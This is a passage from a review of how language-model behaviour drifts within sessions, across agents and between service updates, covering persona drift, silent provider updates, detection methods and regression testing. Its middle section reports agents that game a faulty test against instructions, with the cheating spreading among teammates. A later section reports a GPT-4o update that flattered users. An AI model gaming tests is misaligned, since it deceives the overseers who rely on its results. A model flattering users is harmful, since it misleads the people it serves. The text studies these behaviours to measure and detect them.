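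Ding and colleagues tried a related intervention on Qwen 3 32B after a long coding session. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end of the axis restored their position but did not improve the judge's scores. They changed only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues found that capping had to act on several layers at once, so the experiment does not show whether capping would have worked.

The two groups also measured different things, which may explain why their results on coding seem to disagree. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model answered coding questions, and found that the persona stayed steady. Ding and colleagues interrupted coding work with personal questions, and found that the persona changed within 25 steps.

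### Noise around a fixed level

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, proposed that drift in a conversation behaves like the weight in a settled cloud, fluctuating around a fixed level. At each turn they compared a model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, using a standard measure of divergence, D. They then fitted the equation

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t)

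A negative b means that large divergences tend to shrink. The estimated equilibrium is −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B, the fit gave a = 15.5 and b = −1.05, so the equilibrium was about 14.8.

In the background section's example with λ = 1 and η = 0.1, b would be −0.1, because each step removes a tenth of the displacement. If b is −1, D(t+1) equals the constant a plus noise, whatever D(t) was. Independent noise around a fixed level would give this result without any gradual pull back. Three of the six fitted values of b lie within 0.05 of −1.

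Another fit, for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, gave b = −2.44. Taken literally, this predicts growing oscillations, because each deviation would be multiplied by 1 + b = −1.44. The likely reason is a lack of data, since the test lasted only eight turns. A random walk that short would usually give a negative b too. The comparison with GPT-4.1 could also miss drift, because both models read the same conversation and might change together.

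The experiments are still evidence against rapid, unlimited growth in drift over eight to ten turns. They are consistent with the early levelling off in Ding and colleagues' sessions and the weak carry-over between turns that Lu and colleagues found. They do not show that longer tasks are safe, since the inherited drift in the trading task came from a 30-step history.

Dongre and colleagues also tested goal reminders on models that played customers with fixed aims. Reminders at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's rating from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. But in the eight-turn test, the estimated equilibrium divergence for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, so their long-run effect on divergence is uncertain.

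*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much bleaker figures, with task success falling from 87% to 51% at an accelerating rate. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they are projections, not measurements of running agents.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also change one another's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test, but an honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

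Working alone, 7% of agents based on gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Teams drift towards cheating because each accepted cheat joins the record and makes further cheating more likely. The effect of extra examples can level off. With gpt-5.6-terra, cheating rose from 17% to 58% after one accepted cheat, but only to 68% after three. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

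Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' previous code without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The experiment ended too soon to show where the spread would level off.

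The planted cheater cannot account for all of the early cases. Eleven per cent is about 21 of the 191 agents that were free to choose, but only six agents could see the planted cheater's code. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

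The tendency to cheat seems to depend on what remains in the context. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

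Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection if other agents could still read it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective when the record marked a cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of warned agents cheated, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

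## Commercial model services whose behaviour changes between dates

Starting a new session clears an agent's context, along with any drift from the old session. If a commercial service still answers the same prompt differently a month later, the cause must be chance, a difference in the input or the provider's equipment, or a new model under the same name.

### Why next month's answer may differ

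Most services pick tokens at random, so identical requests get different answers. As in Nicholson's test, the answers still vary at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. Servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. A computer that keeps three digits gets 100 for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 when adding from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Such a difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

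Services give different answers to identical requests mainly because their load varies, according to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines that Willison (2025) quotes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests in the company's test produced 80 different answers. When the arithmetic no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

The input can also change even when the user types the same words. Providers put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, and may add search results or today's date. The average quality a company measures across all its answers also changes when its customers start asking harder questions.

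A commercial model service can change its behaviour because of a serving fault, in which the weights are correct but the software or hardware running the model is faulty. The provider may also replace the model and keep the name.

Frozen weights cannot wander, because an unlucky token in one conversation leaves no trace in the weights that answer the next user.

A model service's behaviour can wander over a series of updates, where the state is the released version and each release is one step. If each release randomly raises or lowers accuracy on a task by 2 points, accuracy is typically 6 points from its starting value after nine releases. Developers who reject any release that scores worse on their tests provide a restoring force, but only for the behaviours they test.

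### The ChatGPT study of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

But all 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the models on 500 composite numbers from the same range, each the product of two primes greater than 30. GPT-4's March version called almost all of them prime, and its June version called almost all of them composite. The model's default answer had changed, which looked like a collapse in accuracy because the original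 test contained only primes.

In the revised study, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites of their own. GPT-4's accuracy on the balanced test fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on such a test. The March score could also come from a simple rule based on the last digit. The new composites came evenly from the range between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called every number prime unless it ended in one of those digits would score about 84% on this test, 100% on the primes alone, and zero on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites. The March version came close to all three results.

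That does not prove that the model used such a rule. Chen and colleagues checked eight of its written solutions by hand and found that the logic was mostly sound and seven of the conclusions were correct. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the model typically listed the possible divisors without dividing by any of them.

The June version of GPT-4 also did not follow the prompt's request to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The effect is clearer in a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. With the request for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without it, the March version scored 27% and the June version 32%, so the newer version was no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped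 writing out the steps.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model gains its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat often. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it changes which capabilities the model shows in response to a given prompt. They acknowledge that this distinction does little to help a developer whose product relied on a prompt that worked before the change.

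OpenAI offered both versions at the same time under dated names. The study therefore shows how far two releases can differ, but not that either changed after release.

### Monitoring from outside

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for unannounced changes by monitoring 189 endpoints, each one model as served by one provider, across ten providers every hour for more than four months (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Each request contained only the letter "x" and asked for one token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.

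Log probabilities fluctuate from request to request, so the researchers compared averages. Every hour they calculated each token's mean log probability over the latest 24 samples and over the previous 24, then averaged the absolute differences across tokens. They reported a change only if this average was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean and above 1.0. A difference of 1.0 means a token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule excludes small changes.

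It still flagged 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate, OpenAI would have had about six, so chance is unlikely to explain the absence.

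The researchers had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Tracking log probabilities is a cheap and sensitive way to detect changes in a model service. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. In controlled tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But it cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether users would notice the change. In one case, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how it converted tokens into text.

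*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a model's answers, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method searches for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, numerical noise makes the service alternate between the two, and even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. In one of them, which the changelog of the host Together AI confirmed, requests for a version of Mistral 7B began going to a different model with 14 billion weights.

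Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, repeatedly sent a fixed set of prompts and compared the distributions of short answers between measurements, using 800 requests for each. In controlled tests, they detected a new model, new serving software or lower numerical precision at the next measurement. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 measurements, because each one added only weak evidence.

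They also followed one open model, Kimi K2, at several hosts. In November 2025, almost every measurement at DeepInfra showed a change, while none did at Moonshot, the model's developer. A month later, another host, Parasail, confirmed that a detected change had coincided with its switch to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. Such a switch can alter a model's answers even when its weights stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors can affect accuracy, especially in models that reason at length.

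### What providers disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines silent updates as changes that materially affect users but that the provider does not disclose. The definition covers changes to system prompts, safety filters and request routing as well as weights. Abraham and Bucknall scored the public documents and interfaces of nine model developers and seven companies that host other developers' models.

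| What the developer provides | Developers out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented name that always refers to one fixed version | 5 |
| A list of which version each general name now refers to | 2 |
| A way for outsiders to match the served model to its safety evaluation | 0 |

The model behind a general name, or alias, can change many times while the name stays the same. Over nineteen months, the model behind DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases. Chatbots are even less transparent, because none of the seven developers that run one discloses which dated version it uses.

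The last row of the table matters most for safety because users cannot independently check that a service still runs the version and filters described in its published evaluation. Anthropic came closest to making this possible by naming a fixed version in its evaluation, although some of the reported figures came from other internal versions. Outside testing could partly help, but six of the nine developers' terms of service restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that may discourage it.

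Abraham and Bucknall argue that the obstacle to offering fixed model versions is not technical. Replicate, a model host, labels each version with a hash, a code computed from the version's contents, so users who record the hash can later request exactly the same version. They must still trust the host to report the hash honestly.

A low score is evidence of missing disclosure, not of secret changes. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

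### A flattering update and three serving faults

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal favoured agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. In dynamical terms,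 the update added a push towards agreement and weakened the restoring force against it. Users saw a sudden change because they received the result of many training steps at once.

OpenAI's tests before release looked good. A small share of users tried the new version and liked it, but such a trial would favour flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and went ahead because of the positive results. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

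Anthropic's trouble in August and September 2025 involved no new model. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three separate faults overlapped:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
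- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
- A change to the token-selection code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. Whether it did so depended on batch size and even on which operations had run before.

Routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too. Some users kept getting worse responses while others noticed nothing, and the complaints pointed to no single cause. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

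Such a fault is hard to see in an average. Suppose misrouting lowers accuracy by 20 points on the requests it affects. If it affects 16% of requests, the overall average falls by 3.2 points, but if it affects 0.8%, the average falls by only 0.16 points. Looking for the symptom directly works better when the symptom is distinctive. Thai characters hardly ever belong in an English answer, so a few cases are enough to indicate a problem. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters.

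OpenAI had to restore older weights to fix its problem, whereas Anthropic corrected the routing and the software and left the weights unchanged.

### How large a fall is evidence?

Suppose a company tests a service with 500 prompts and it answers 84% correctly. If the prompts are a random sample of the company's work, the standard error of this score is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 500) = 0.016

or 1.6 points. Next month the company runs 500 new prompts. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 points.

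A fall of 5 points, to 79%, is then about 2.2 standard errors. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large, up or down, about 3% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold for a single comparison, but a company that compares two fresh samples every week should expect one or two such gaps a year. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats a difference of five standard errors as beyond doubt, which is nearly 12 points here.

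Using the same prompts both times, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends, usually reduces the standard error, because hard prompts tend to be hard in both runs. A 5-point fall means a net loss of 25 correct answers. If 30 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is only about 1.2 points, and the fall is more than four times as large. If 80 answers got worse and 55 got better, the net loss is the same, but the standard error is back at 2.3 points. The company can find out how many answers change by chance by running the whole set twice on one day.

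Neither calculation holds if the prompts come in groups. Ten questions about one document tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than ten unrelated questions.

The early stage of Anthropic's routing fault would be hard to detect even with a large sample. Each run would need about 420,000 independent prompts for a fall of 0.16 points to reach two standard errors.

### Noise, a jump, drift or a random walk

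A series of comparisons can show what kind of change has occurred, which a single comparison cannot. Suppose the company runs 500 fresh prompts every month for two years. The table gives the mean squared displacement of the score, in squared percentage points, for four possible histories. In the second, accuracy falls by 5 points halfway through. In the third, it falls by 0.4 points a month. In the fourth, it moves up or down at random each month, typically by 1.4 points.

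| Gap in months | Noise only | One jump | Directed drift | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 17.4 |
| 12 | 5.4 | 30.4 | 28.4 | 29.4 |

Noise alone gives a flat column. The other columns all rise to about 30, and with only 24 runs their shapes would be hard to tell apart.

The order of the scores is more informative. With a single jump, the scores are level before the jump and level again after it. The difference between the averages of the first twelve runs and the last twelve has a standard error of 0.7 points, so a 5-point jump stands out. With directed drift, the scores also fall within each year, by about three times the standard error of that fall. A single random walk can easily resemble a trend or a jump.

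Testing more prompts would reduce measurement noise but would not increase the number of releases. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year by the time it released the one it later withdrew. If each update moved some behaviour up or down at random with equal probability, all five would move it in the same direction one time in 16. Even perfect measurements of five updates therefore could not firmly distinguish directed drift from a random walk. Knowing the cause, such as a reward signal that favours agreement, can be better evidence of direction than the scores.

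A company that wants an early warning cannot wait two years. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for an unknown date when results start to follow a different distribution. Chauvin and colleagues suggest the cumulative sum chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, as an alternative to their own rule. If many earlier runs have established a baseline of 84%, the company could take each run's shortfall below 84, subtract 2.5, and add the result to a running total that never goes below zero. The total stays near zero when scores vary only through ordinary noise. After a lasting 5-point fall, it grows by about 2.5 per run, and an alarm set at 5 typically goes off within two or three runs. False alarms are very rare, because a single bad monthly run triggers the alarm only if the score falls below 76.5%.

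### What pinning and testing can prevent

A developer who pins a version requests a fixed, dated model instead of an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a new model. The developer then chooses when to update, and can run the same prompts on the old and new versions on the same day, which rules out a change in the test as the cause of any difference.

Pinning a version works only as long as the provider keeps that version available and honours its name. The Mistral model that Together AI redirected had a version number in its name. Pinning also does not prevent serving faults, and it may not cover the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a decline in the company's coding tool in March and April 2026 that did not affect its API. Anthropic had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort and added an instruction to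 the system prompt to give shorter answers, and a bug had repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

Regression tests check whether a new version still does what the old one did. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that developers write down the behaviour their product needs, test each kind of risk separately, and block an update that fails any test. Separate tests keep an improvement in one area from hiding a failure in another. In a small trial with 25 prompts and several Claude models, login code stayed stable across versions, but structured data output often broke.

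In the same trial, one database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change in the provider's systems, but with only three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness could also explain it. Verifying a strict reliability requirement takes many more runs, because a service that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row.

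Developers can use tests to block a bad update only if they can choose whether to adopt it. If the provider changes the model or the servers behind a pinned name, the same tests can at best detect the change afterwards, and only if developers keep running them. Developers who need more certainty can run an open-weight model on their own machines, with fixed software and batch-independent arithmetic, so that the same input gives the same output on every date.
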